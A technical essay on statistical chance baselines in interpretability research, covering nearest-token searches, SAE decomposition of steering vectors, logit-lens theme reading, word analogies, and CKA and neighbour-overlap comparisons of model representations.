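To interpret a direction, researchers often look for the vocabulary tokens whose vectors lie closest to it. Unlike in the WordNet tests, where the word lists are fixed in advance, the researcher selects these tokens by their scores. The highest of 256,000 cosines is well above zero even for a random direction. The match improves further if the researcher can add several tokens together, or decide afterwards what the top tokens have in common.

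### The best of many cosines

Suppose a target direction and N candidate vectors are all random and isotropic in d dimensions. Each cosine is then roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. The probability that a cosine is more than t standard deviations above zero falls roughly as e^(−t²/2), so about N·e^(−t²/2) candidates exceed that level. This number drops to one at t = √(2 ln N), which gives

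best cosine ≈ √(2 ln N / d).

The language model Gemma-2-2B has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and 2,304 dimensions. The standard deviation is 1/48, or 0.021, and √(2 ln N) is 4.99, so the formula gives a best match of 0.104. This is slightly too high, because e^(−t²/2) overstates the probability of such large values. A more exact calculation gives an expected best match of 4.6 standard deviations, or 0.096.

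A single random cosine reaches 0.10 less than once in a million tries, but about one random direction in five has a best match at least that high in the vocabulary. A best match must exceed 0.106 to be among the top 5% of random searches.

The expected best cosine grows slowly with the number of candidates. It is 0.052 with 100 candidates, 0.080 with 10,000, and 0.096 with 256,000, and doubling the vocabulary from 256,000 adds 0.003. Searching that vocabulary with a separate direction from each of 30 layers would raise the expected best match from 0.096 to about 0.110. The same formula applies to the best of many layer pairs in a comparison of two models, and to the nearest of thousands of SAE features.

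### Correlated tokens

Real token vectors are neither independent nor evenly spread. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) reports the singular values of Gemma-2-2B's unembedding, which measure how far the token vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The largest was 410 and the next was 107, so the token vectors have about 15 times as much total squared length along the first direction as along the second.

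If the target is isotropic, this unevenness lowers the expected best match. Each token's cosine with the target still has a standard deviation of 1/√d, but similar tokens have similar cosines, so the search has fewer independent chances to find a high one. If every pair of tokens had a cosine of 0.5, the expected best match would fall from 0.096 to about 0.07.

Real targets, though, usually come from a model's activations or weights and may extend along the same strong directions as the tokens, which raises the best cosine expected by chance. If the target and the tokens all used the same 100 directions equally, the best of 256,000 unrelated tokens would have a cosine of about 0.44. The chance level for a real search could lie anywhere in this range, and the only reliable way to find it is to run the search on random targets that resemble the real one.

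### Sums of several tokens

A direction may not match any single token but still resemble a sum of several. Matching pursuit is a simple algorithm for finding such sums. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, use it to express a model's activations as sums of a few stored activations. With a dictionary of vectors of length 1, it works as follows:

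1. Start with the target as the residual, the part still to explain.
2. Find the dictionary vector whose dot product with the residual is largest, ignoring the sign.
3. Multiply that vector by the dot product and subtract the result from the residual.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the sum has the desired number of terms.

Suppose the target is (5, 3, 1) and the dictionary is a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and c = (0, 0, 1). The dot products with the target are 5, 5.4 and 1, so the algorithm picks b and subtracts 5.4b, which leaves (1.76, −1.32, 1). The dot products with this remainder are 1.76, 0 and 1, so it picks a. After two steps the sum is 5.4b + 1.76a = (5, 4.32, 0), which has a cosine of 0.97 with the target. The exact decomposition is 2.75a + 3.75b + c, so a sum can match the target closely and still have the wrong coefficients.

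With a random target, each step removes a share c² of the residual's squared length, where c is the best cosine found in that step. If c is 0.10 every time, 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, remains after ten steps. The ten tokens account for the other 10%, so their sum has a cosine of √0.10, or about 0.31, with the target. The actual cosine is slightly lower, about 0.28, because the algorithm uses up the best tokens first. For a single random pair, a cosine of 0.28 would be more than 13 standard deviations from zero. About forty tokens would reach a cosine of 0.5, and any 2,304 linearly independent tokens can reproduce any target exactly.

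Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) included a random comparison for a search of this kind in *Line of Sight*. They studied LLaVA-NeXT, a language model that also accepts images, and built steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. Each vector was the average activation on images of one class, such as pizza, minus the average for another class. They used gradient descent instead of matching pursuit to approximate each vector as a sum of features from an SAE's dictionary of about 32,000. Sums of fewer than 100 features approximated the vectors well, and sums of 20 steered the model about as well as the original vectors.

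Random vectors were much harder to approximate. By a rough calculation, the best 100 features from a random dictionary of that size would reach a cosine of only about 0.5 with an isotropic target in 4,096 dimensions. But the steering vectors and the SAE features both come from the model's activations, so they probably share strong directions that an isotropic vector lacks. The gap therefore doesn't show that the dictionary contains the image classes specifically. A fairer target would be the difference between two groups of images chosen at random, which keeps the spread of the activations but removes the classes.

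### Steering vectors and the zero vector

Instead of searching an SAE's dictionary, one can pass the steering vector through the SAE's own encoder. The encoder computes

f(a) = σ(Wa + b),

where a is the input, W is a matrix, b is a fixed vector called the bias, and σ sets negative values to zero. Each entry of f is the activation of one feature. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, show that this method can give nearly the same answer for any steering vector.

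They built a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in a version of Gemma-2-2B trained to follow instructions. They then compared its top features with those of a vector of zeros:

| Feature | Activation for corrigibility vector | Activation for zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | below 10.74 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
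| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

The zero vector's features come entirely from the bias. The SAE learned this bias from ordinary activations, which share a large offset. For example, activations have a large negative projection onto feature 4888, and a bias of 86 cancels this. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so it lacks the offset, but the encoder still adds the bias. Making the steering vector longer doesn't restore the offset. Features 4888 and 15603 ranked first and second for all seven behaviours that Mayne and colleagues tested.

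Mayne and colleagues' conclusion that the decomposition reflects only the bias is slightly too strong. Feature 12695's activation is at least 12 units higher for the corrigibility vector than for the zero vector. Feature 4107 is an even clearer exception, with an activation of 29 for a steering vector for short-sighted choices. Subtracting the zero vector's activations would bring out these features and remove the ones that appear for every input.

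This subtraction also doesn't stop σ from removing negative values. Of the features active on the prompts used to build the corrigibility vector, 51% were more active on the prompts without the behaviour. The steering vector should therefore reduce these features, but the encoder can only give them a value of zero. It may also activate a different feature in their place. Feature 14004 was active mainly on prompts without corrigibility, and its direction has a cosine of −0.82 with that of feature 3517. Pointing away from feature 14004 therefore means pointing towards feature 3517, which the decomposition lists as active although it was rarely active on either kind of prompt.

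Mayne and colleagues propose separately decomposing the activations with the behaviour and those without it, then subtracting the results. The SAE then receives only the kind of input it was trained on, and the differences can be negative, but the result combines the errors of two decompositions.

### Token lists and themes

The most common way to search a vocabulary is the logit lens, which lists the tokens that the unembedding scores highest for a direction. The scores are dot products, so a token with a long vector can rank high without an especially high cosine. A random direction also produces a full list of top tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, under the isotropic null, the twentieth-best token has a cosine of about 0.08, close to the best token's 0.096.

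Someone who reads the list looking for a theme is doing a second search. Suppose each possible theme covers 2% of the vocabulary and counts as found if at least 4 of 30 tokens fit it. Thirty random tokens would meet that threshold for a theme chosen in advance about 0.3% of the time. But if the reader can recognise 200 such themes, and the themes are independent, the tokens would meet it for at least one theme about 44% of the time. Similar tokens also tend to appear together, because a direction that happens to be close to "dog" is usually also close to "Dog" and "dogs".

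Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, measured how often random directions produce themes. They studied value vectors, fixed vectors that each feed-forward layer of a transformer weights and adds to the activation. They took 160 value vectors from WikiLM, a model trained on Wikipedia, and 120 from GPT-2. Graduate students in language processing read each vector's top 30 tokens and looked for patterns shared by at least four tokens. For comparison, the students did the same for ten random vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the real ones.

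In WikiLM, the annotators linked 55.1% of tokens to a pattern for real vectors and 22.7% for random ones. In GPT-2, the figures were 37% and 16%. In both models, the percentage for random vectors was about 40% of that for real ones. The annotators found an average of about 0.5 patterns per random vector and more than one per real vector.

The kind of theme distinguished real from random vectors better than the overall rate of themes did. Annotators found no semantic or syntactic themes in WikiLM's random lists, only names, which make up much of its vocabulary. In GPT-2, they assigned 24.9% of real tokens and 4% of random tokens to semantic themes. A list of foods is therefore much stronger evidence than a list of surnames. These rates are imprecise because there were so few random vectors. A covariance-matched null might also produce more themes, since its vectors would tend to lie along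 the same directions as the real ones.

The rate also depends on what people read. The earlier result that 82% of random directions had a common pattern among their top sentences comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Its annotators judged sets of ten sentences for 25 neurons and 33 random directions. The 82% is based on sets with a pattern, while Geva and colleagues count tokens. A sentence also has a topic, style and grammatical form, any of which could be the common pattern.

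*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) replaces the annotators with an automatic score, the average similarity of the listed tokens in a separate word embedding. The tuned lens applies a learned correction to each layer before the unembedding. For one set of directions taken from the attention weights of a small model, Pythia-125M, the average scores were:

| Directions | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
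|---|---|---|
| From real weights | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| From shuffled weights | 0.070 | 0.116 |

Shuffled weights scored as high under the tuned lens as real weights did under the logit lens. Without the shuffled baseline, the tuned lens would seem to have made the real directions much more interpretable, but most of the increase also appears with shuffled weights. Most real directions scored no higher than random ones, and a minority with very high scores produced most of the difference in the averages. A paper that prints its five clearest lists could be drawing them from this minority.

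Miyashita's study has no such comparison. It lists the top 20 tokens for each of the 30 strongest directions in the unembeddings of three models and interprets the lists. Some interpretations hardly need a null model. One Gemma-2-2B list consists mostly of English spellings with the long s, which printers stopped using around 1800, and a random direction would be very unlikely to produce such a list. Other interpretations are more doubtful. Miyashita reads a GPT-OSS-120B list containing "auditor", "Auditor", "evangel", "imperson", "Avatar", "vamp" and "sabot" as concepts of authority, legitimacy and their subversion, a theme so broad that it could fit many random lists.

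The study also scores each list by the average cosine between its tokens' unembedding vectors. This score averaged 0.39 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.14 for GPT-OSS-120B. The gap may have little to do with themes, because Gemma's dominant first direction probably raises the cosine between most pairs of tokens, related or not. The average cosine of random token pairs in each model would show how much of the gap comes from this effect.

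The choice of projection method widens the search further. According to *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), one can project an SAE feature onto the vocabulary using either its encoder or its decoder vector, and either the embedding or the unembedding, which gives four token lists per feature. The study chose one option by testing them on small samples of features, which is safer than picking the clearest of the four lists for each feature.

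Token lists can also mislead in the opposite way, by making a meaningful direction look like noise. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, examined function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as forming plurals. Each is the average activation after examples of the task minus the average without them. Some made the model answer correctly more than 90% of the time, yet their top tokens included fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "oman". On average, correct answers made up 0.3 to 3.5% of the top 50 tokens, depending on the model. Even this may be above chance, since the 60 to 95 answers for each task are a tiny part of each model's vocabulary. Nadaf suggests that function vectors encode an instruction that later layers carry out, rather than the answer itself.

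Conversely, a direction can match the right tokens perfectly without being useful for steering. Rajaram and colleagues also built steering vectors by subtracting one class name's unembedding vector from another's. These changed the model's descriptions of images no more effectively than random vectors did.

This is partly because the unembedding predicts the next token rather than describing the current one. *LatentLens* (2026) studies how language models process images. For an image patch showing the written word "couch", the logit lens returned "es" or "potato", which are plausible continuations ("couches" and "couch potato"). *LatentLens* also found that logit-lens lists often contain punctuation, word fragments and unrelated Chinese tokens, and that a higher score does not necessarily mean a more interpretable description.

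### Hub tokens

Some tokens appear on many lists, regardless of direction. In high-dimensional data, a few points are often among the nearest neighbours of very many others. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, call a token a hub if it is among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 points.

They first looked at next-token predictions for 50,000 short text passages from each of three collections. In all five models, at least one token was among the ten most likely for more than 10,000 passages. These hubs were common tokens such as "the", "and", commas and line breaks. They are useful guesses, since Pythia's top prediction was correct 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% of the time when it was not. But the logit lens will often list hubs too, so finding "the" near a direction is weak evidence about that direction.

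When Nielsen and colleagues instead measured distances between the tokens' unembedding vectors, the hubs were mostly junk. Pythia's were long runs of spaces, OPT's included "madeupword0000", and OLMo's were fragments such as "glimp" and "supernat". In Pythia and OPT, no two of these vectors are very close together, which may explain the hubs. When distances are nearly equal, a vector slightly closer to the centre than the rest becomes the nearest neighbour of many others. Distances in OLMo, Mistral and Llama don't follow this pattern, and the cause of their hubs is unknown. Scaling all vectors to length 1, which gives the same neighbour rankings as cosine similarity, removed the problem only in OLMo.

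Nielsen and colleagues recommend correcting for hubs in such comparisons. One simple correction is to score each token against many random targets, then rank tokens by how many standard deviations the real score is above that token's average random score. The random targets must have the same mean and covariance as real directions. With isotropic targets, every token has the same distribution of cosines, so no hubs would stand out.

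### Word analogies

Researchers had to deal with most of these problems in the 2010s, when they tested word embeddings with analogies. To complete "debug is to debugging as scream is to …", one computes debugging − debug + scream and looks for the word with the nearest vector. If that word is "screaming", researchers usually conclude that the offset from a verb to its "-ing" form is about the same for both verbs.

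For a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands of words, the chance of guessing the answer at random is almost zero. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, argued that this is the wrong baseline, because the answer is often close to one of the question words anyway. For an analogy a : a* :: b : ?, he compared the standard method with simpler ones:

- Only-B returns the nearest neighbour of b and ignores the other two words.
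- Ignore-A searches near a* + b and leaves out a.
- Add-Opposite subtracts the offset from b instead of adding it.

In embeddings trained with a context of five words on either side, the standard method averaged 60% accuracy over 14 kinds of analogy, compared with 24% for Only-B and 31% for Ignore-A. For plurals, Only-B reached 70%, and even moving in the wrong direction gave 45%. A correct plural therefore shows mainly that "bananas" is close to "banana". The baselines also changed the comparison between embeddings. With a context of two words, the standard method had its lowest overall accuracy, 53%, but its largest advantage over Only-B, 42 percentage points.

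Nearly all analogy studies also exclude the three question words from the search. When Linzen allowed them, the nearest word was the starting word, b, in 93% of cases and a* in 5%. The offset therefore seldom moves the vector closer to the answer than to b, and excluding the question words hides this.

When the analogies were reversed, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average, and from 69% to 17% for American cities and states. Consistent offsets should work equally well in both directions, because reversing an analogy only changes the offset's sign. The drop for cities and states is partly due to the question format, since Chicago is in only one state but Illinois has many cities that would be correct answers. Still, across the 14 categories, the changes in accuracy correlated at 0.72 with those for Only-B, which does not use the offset.

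These results show that the test is flawed, but not whether the offsets are consistent. To find out, Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, compared the offsets directly. They used 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, computed the offset of every pair, and averaged the cosines between offsets from the same relation. Then they did the same for word pairs with the wrong partners:

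| Word pairs | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopedic | Lexical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real relation | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| Same words, partners shuffled | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| Start and end words from different relations of one type | 0.147 | 0.120 | 0.260 | 0.093 |
| Start and end words from relations of different types | 0.175 | 0.173 | 0.223 | 0.134 |
| Random words | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

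The encyclopedic relations include countries and capitals, and the lexical ones include synonyms and antonyms. In three of the four columns, some mismatched pairs had offsets that were closer to parallel than those of the real relation. This can happen because words of one kind lie close together. If all countries are in one region and all capitals in another, every offset from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, even from France to Beijing. The random-word baseline of 0.000 does not account for this effect.

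The shuffled row is the right comparison for a claim about pairing, because it keeps both groups of words and changes only how they are paired. Fournier and colleagues turned this comparison into a pairing consistency score, the probability that two real offsets are more parallel than two shuffled ones. A score of 0.5 means no difference. The real relations scored 0.851 for inflection, 0.679 for derivation, 0.559 for encyclopedic relations and 0.539 for lexical ones, while every kind of randomised set scored between 0.499 and 0.501. The embeddings therefore encode grammatical relations such as plurals as offsets, but most of the parallelism among country-capital offsets comes from the two groups of words rather than from how they are paired.

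Some embeddings also ranked differently on pairing consistency than on analogy accuracy. On inflection, Numberbatch had a lower analogy accuracy than word2vec (36% against 69%) but a higher pairing consistency (0.924 against 0.851).

### Controls for a search

Each of these searches needs a null model that includes the same search. For a token list, this means drawing random targets with the same mean and covariance as real directions, finding the best tokens for each, and comparing their scores with the best scores for the real direction. If the researcher tried several layers, projections or numbers of tokens and kept the best result, the same must be done for each random target. For a direction computed as the difference between two averages, shuffling the example labels and recomputing the difference is often easier than estimating a covariance matrix, and it preserves any bias from the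 subtraction.

Held-out words can test whether a theme extends beyond the list that suggested it. If the top 20 tokens suggest "animals", a researcher can take other animal words from an independent source such as WordNet, remove spelling variants of the top 20, and check whether the remaining words score higher than unrelated words of similar frequency. Animal words resemble one another, so a random direction that is close to a few of them will often be close to others as well. The test therefore also needs a baseline of random directions, with a theme chosen from each direction's top 20 tokens in the same way.

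Using held-out words also avoids the bias that comes from comparing vectors with an average that includes them, as in the WordNet plots. A formula from Fournier and colleagues gives an average cosine of 0.14 between the offsets of 50 unrelated word pairs and the mean direction of those same offsets.

Naming themes is harder to control, because the person reading a list may know what the direction is supposed to mean. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) used a blind procedure to evaluate the concepts in a model. For each of 100 concepts, nine annotators saw only a list of words, proposed a name, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the words formed a recognisable concept. In a second phase, eight annotators rated candidate names in random order without knowing where each came from, and nobody rated a name they had written. Mixing lists from random directions into the first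 phase would measure how often people find themes in noise.

Word intrusion tests a direction without naming it. In the version used in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), a judge sees four of the top words for one coordinate and an intruder from the bottom half of that coordinate's ranking, and has to pick out the intruder. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time, but the right baseline for an interpretable direction is the judge's accuracy on random directions. The top words of a random direction may also resemble one another more than they resemble the intruder, so a judge could beat 20% without any real concept.

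## Comparing the representations of two models

Scores that compare two whole models start from two tables of activations on the same n inputs, X with d_x columns and Y with d_y columns. Row i of each table is one model's vector for input i.

### CKA, canonical correlation and neighbour overlap

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) first subtracts each column's mean. For each model it then builds an n × n table of dot products between inputs, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, and takes the cosine between these two tables as if each were one long vector:

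CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖).

This is linear CKA. Other versions replace the dot product with a different similarity function. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating all of a model's vectors together or multiplying them by the same number does not change it.

Suppose one model maps "cat", "dog" and "car" to the numbers 1, 1 and −2, and another maps them to (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−2, 0). Both place the car apart from the animals, and their CKA is 36/(6 × 6.32) = 0.95. If we swap the second model's vectors for "cat" and "car", CKA only drops to 0.47. The average over all six ways of matching the rows is 0.63, so with these three inputs a CKA of 0.6 would not be evidence that the models are similar.

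Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The usual score is the average of the correlations. Applying an invertible linear transformation to either space doesn't change the score, so directions with almost no variance count as much as high-variance ones. The variant SVCCA therefore keeps only each model's highest-variance directions before computing the correlations.

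Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses less information, because it depends on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far away they are. For each input, one lists the k nearest other inputs in each model and computes the share that appear on both lists. The score is the average share over all inputs.

### Why unrelated representations score above zero

If two representations are independent, the true covariance between any column of X and any column of Y is zero. The covariance measured on n inputs is not exactly zero, though, and CKA squares these covariances, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. In their retest of the Platonic hypothesis, Gröger and colleagues derive the expected total. If the columns are uncorrelated and have variance 1, each measured covariance has mean 0 and variance 1/(n − 1). There are d_x·d_y of them, so their squares add up to

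d_x·d_y / (n − 1)

on average. For two models with 4,096 columns and 1,024 inputs, this is about 16,400.

The denominator of CKA compares each model with itself in the same way. It contains the 4,096 true variances of 1 plus the same 16,400 from chance covariances, about 20,500 in total. Chance CKA is therefore about 16,400/20,500 = 0.80. For two isotropic representations of equal width, the general formula is

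chance CKA ≈ r / (1 + r), where r = d/n.

The table shows the chance level of all three measures for 1,024 inputs. For CCA, it gives the average squared correlation, whose chance level is d/(n − 1).

| Columns per model | CKA | Squared canonical correlation | Overlap of 10 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 768 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

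CCA reaches 1 because weighted sums of n − 1 independent columns can reproduce any centred list of n numbers. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, the average correlation instead peaked near d = n and then fell roughly as n/d. Their average probably divides by the number of columns, although at most n − 1 correlations can exist. SVCCA avoids most of this problem because its chance level depends on the number of directions kept, not on the model's width.

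The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) at any width, because each of an input's k neighbours in one model has that probability of being on the other model's list if the two lists are unrelated. Hubs do not change this average.

Width also inflates CKA when two representations are related. If the true value is c, the measured value for isotropic data is about (c + r)/(1 + r). At r = 4, a true CKA of 0 becomes 0.80 and a true CKA of 0.25 becomes 0.85, so true values from 0 to 1 give measured values from 0.8 to 1. With many more columns than inputs, all inputs are nearly perpendicular and about equally long. The tables K and L then have large, nearly equal diagonal entries and relatively small entries elsewhere, which makes any two such tables similar.

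Real activations are far from isotropic, which lowers the chance level. The mean CKA over all possible shuffles of the rows is exactly

√(D_x·D_y) / (n − 1),

where D_x and D_y are the effective dimensions computed from the two centred tables. In the animal example they are 1 and 1.6, and √1.6/2 = 0.63. With 1,024 inputs, two representations with an effective dimension of 50 have a chance CKA of about 0.05, no matter how many columns they have.

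Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, measured the chance level of CKA for the middle layers of ten language models by shuffling 200 sentence beginnings. It was 0.316, which corresponds to an effective dimension of about 63. Raw CKA rose from 0.35 to 0.73 with model size, and Picozzi attributes this rise to chance inflation. That may be partly right, but 0.316 is a single figure for all sizes, and finding out how much of the rise is due to chance would require a separate chance level for each size. The study also correlated the rank order of distances between inputs in the two models. This measure leaves out the comparison of each input with itself, and its chance level was 0.001.

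### Debiased CKA

One can also compute CKA with the diagonals of K and L set to zero. With small adjustments for the centring, this gives an estimate of the numerator that averages zero for unrelated representations. Debiased CKA uses the same kind of estimate in the denominator as well. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) tested it on random tables with 1,024 rows, comparing a table of 1,024 columns with others of 10 to 250,000 columns. Debiased CKA correctly showed no similarity. By the formula above, ordinary CKA should rise from about 0.07 to 0.71 over the same range.

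Without debiasing, adding noise can make two representations look more alike. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports this effect for ordinary CKA and uses debiased CKA as its main measure. Noise spreads the variance over more directions, which raises the effective dimension and therefore the similarity expected by chance.

Debiased CKA is not strictly unbiased, because it is a ratio of two estimates. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that CKA has no unbiased estimator. They also describe a second bias, which arises when the measured neurons are only a sample of a larger population, as in brain recordings. The denominator then pairs each neuron with itself, which makes the denominator too large and CKA too low. Comparing all the coordinates of two particular layers avoids this second bias.

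Xiong and colleagues instead study a distance, the squared length of the difference between the two models' centred tables of dot products. It has an unbiased estimator whose accuracy doesn't get worse as the inputs become more complex. A distance of zero means that two representations are identical, but the distance to expect between unrelated representations depends on the size and spread of each, so the measure has no built-in chance baseline.

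### The best of many layer pairs

Researchers rarely know in advance which layer of one model should match which layer of the other, so they often compute the score for every pair of layers and report the highest. Models with 32 and 24 layers have 768 pairs, and the more pairs are compared, the higher the best score tends to be by chance. When Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of models whose layers were pure noise, the best CKA was higher with 128 layers per model than with 2.

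The increase in CKA from searching for the best layer pair depends mainly on the number of inputs, n. Over random shuffles, the CKA of a given layer pair has a standard deviation of at most about √2/n, which is 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs and 0.028 for 50. If the scores are roughly normal, the highest of 16,384 independent pairs lies about four standard deviations above the mean, so the search adds less than 0.006 with 1,024 inputs but about 0.11 with 50.

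In real networks, layers differ in effective dimension, so the search for the maximum also favours layers with the highest chance CKA. With 1,024 inputs, chance CKA is 0.20 for two layers with an effective dimension of 200 and 0.02 for two layers with an effective dimension of 20. A deeper model offers more layers to choose from.

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and search together:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and record the highest, T.
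2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, with the same permutation for all of its layers.
3. Recompute the scores of all pairs and record the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times.
5. Sort all the recorded maxima, including T, and take the value 95% of the way up as the critical value τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
6. Report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if T is below τ.

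The same permutation must be used for all layers because neighbouring layers contain similar vectors, so the 768 layer pairs give far fewer than 768 independent chances of a high score. Shuffling each layer separately would make the pairs' scores independent and set τ too high. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the best result is too lenient, because the best calibrated score still rises with the number of layers.

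The method takes little compute for CKA, because shuffling the inputs only reorders a table of already computed dot products. On an old consumer graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per layer pair.

Step 6 keeps a perfect score at 1 and moves the critical value to 0. In the isotropic example, the shuffled scores vary so little that τ is close to 0.80, and a measured CKA of 0.85 becomes (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.25, which is the true value. Calibration recovers the true value only if both representations are about equally wide. For isotropic representations with 128 and 8,192 columns and 1,024 inputs, the calibrated score would be less than half the true CKA. When one model grows wider and the other stays the same, calibration can hide part of a real increase in similarity.

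### The Platonic hypothesis retested

Huh and colleagues based the Platonic hypothesis partly on the finding that better language models are more similar to vision models. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs), using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. The representations had between 0.19 and 8 times as many dimensions as there were inputs. For each similarity measure, they took the score of the highest-scoring pair of layers and correlated it with the language models' capability, before and after calibration.

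| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Overlap of 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Procrustes rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. Its row comes from a smaller set of 48 pairs.

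Gröger and colleagues conclude that the apparent convergence in global structure largely disappears, while convergence in local neighbourhoods is real. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Their claim about global structure is somewhat too strong. A correlation of 0.45 is much weaker than 0.86 but still a trend, and the unequal widths may have lowered it. All 204 pairs also remained significantly similar by both CKA and neighbour overlap, most with the smallest p-value possible with 500 shuffles. Global similarity therefore clearly exists, and the dispute is about whether it grows with capability.

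Something other than width and ordinary search must contribute to the result in the debiased CKA row. This measure already corrects for width, and by the estimate above, searching the layers should raise its critical value to only about 0.01. Such a small correction would not normally remove a correlation of 0.65.

Calibration, however, could hardly have changed the trend in neighbour overlap. The chance level is about 0.01 for every pair of models, so calibration subtracts almost the same amount from every score and leaves the correlation as it was. This confirms that width did not cause the trend, but other factors, such as the choice of inputs, might still explain it.

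Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that representational similarity has no true scale against which to check a calibrated score, and that their shuffling, like any permutation test, is valid only if the inputs are exchangeable. Xiong and colleagues add that a zero point found by shuffling doesn't correct for an unrepresentative sample of inputs or neurons.

### Neighbours without distances

According to Gröger and colleagues, models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close those neighbours are. Their evidence comes from a version of CKA that replaces each dot product with exp(−distance²/2σ²), which is near 1 for two inputs much closer together than σ and near 0 for two inputs much farther apart. At σ = 0.1, raw scores were close to 1, but calibrated scores were about 0 and most pairs of models were not significantly similar.

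This setting is too narrow to test the claim. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found an average cosine of 0.80 between an image and its nearest neighbour in one vision model, on the same 1,024 inputs. For vectors of length 1, that is a squared distance of 0.4, which gives a similarity of exp(−0.4/0.02), or about two billionths. Even nearest neighbours therefore count as unrelated, and the measure compares two tables with ones on the diagonal and values near zero almost everywhere else.

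*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) reports a more careful test. Neighbour overlap is local and compares only *which* inputs are related, while CKA is global and compares numerical values. To separate these two differences, the paper adds a global measure that compares only which inputs are related. It builds each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length, and computes the share of links that appear in both trees. For unrelated models this share would be 2/n, or 0.002.

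After the same calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally grew with model size. Across pairs, this overlap had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the neighbour overlap. You et al. conclude that convergence extends to global structure. But at least half of the spanning tree's links are local, because the tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. The two measures would therefore probably correlate highly even if models agreed on nothing beyond close neighbours.

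They then kept the same links but weighted each shared link by exp(−|log ratio|/t), where the ratio is the link's length in one model divided by its length in the other. With a smaller t, the same difference in length reduces the weight more. The table shows how much of the original calibrated score remained.

| t | Neighbour overlap | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
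| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The decline is unsurprising, because any mismatch removes the overlap if t is small enough. If the log ratios follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.17, a typical difference in length of about 18%, the formula predicts 85%, 37% and 6% for the neighbour overlap, very close to the observed values. Whether 18% is a large difference depends on how much these lengths vary. Distances to near neighbours tend to be similar in high dimensions, so a fair baseline would reassign the lengths at random among the shared links.

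The increase with model size also became weaker as t shrank, for both measures and for both language and vision models. This result is more informative, and the same happened in 143 pairs of video and text models. It supports the view that models converge more in which inputs are related than in exact distances. The evidence is not conclusive, because at small t a few links with nearly identical lengths determine the score, and the added noise weakens any trend.

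### How local is local?

Koepke and colleagues accept that neighbour overlap is above chance but doubt that it shows convergence. Ten neighbours are about 1% of 1,024 inputs. In so small a collection, the image nearest to the original may have little to do with it, and two models can agree on that image because the collection contains no better match.

They therefore kept the same 1,024 queries and searched for neighbours in larger collections. Between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the overlap in the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 inputs to 0.008 with 15 million. The overlap in the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. For pairs of models of the same kind, such as two vision models, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. The overlap between image and text models also stayed stable if the number of neighbours compared grew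 in proportion to the collection, but the nearest 1% of 15 million inputs is 150,000 neighbours, which is too many to count as a local neighbourhood.

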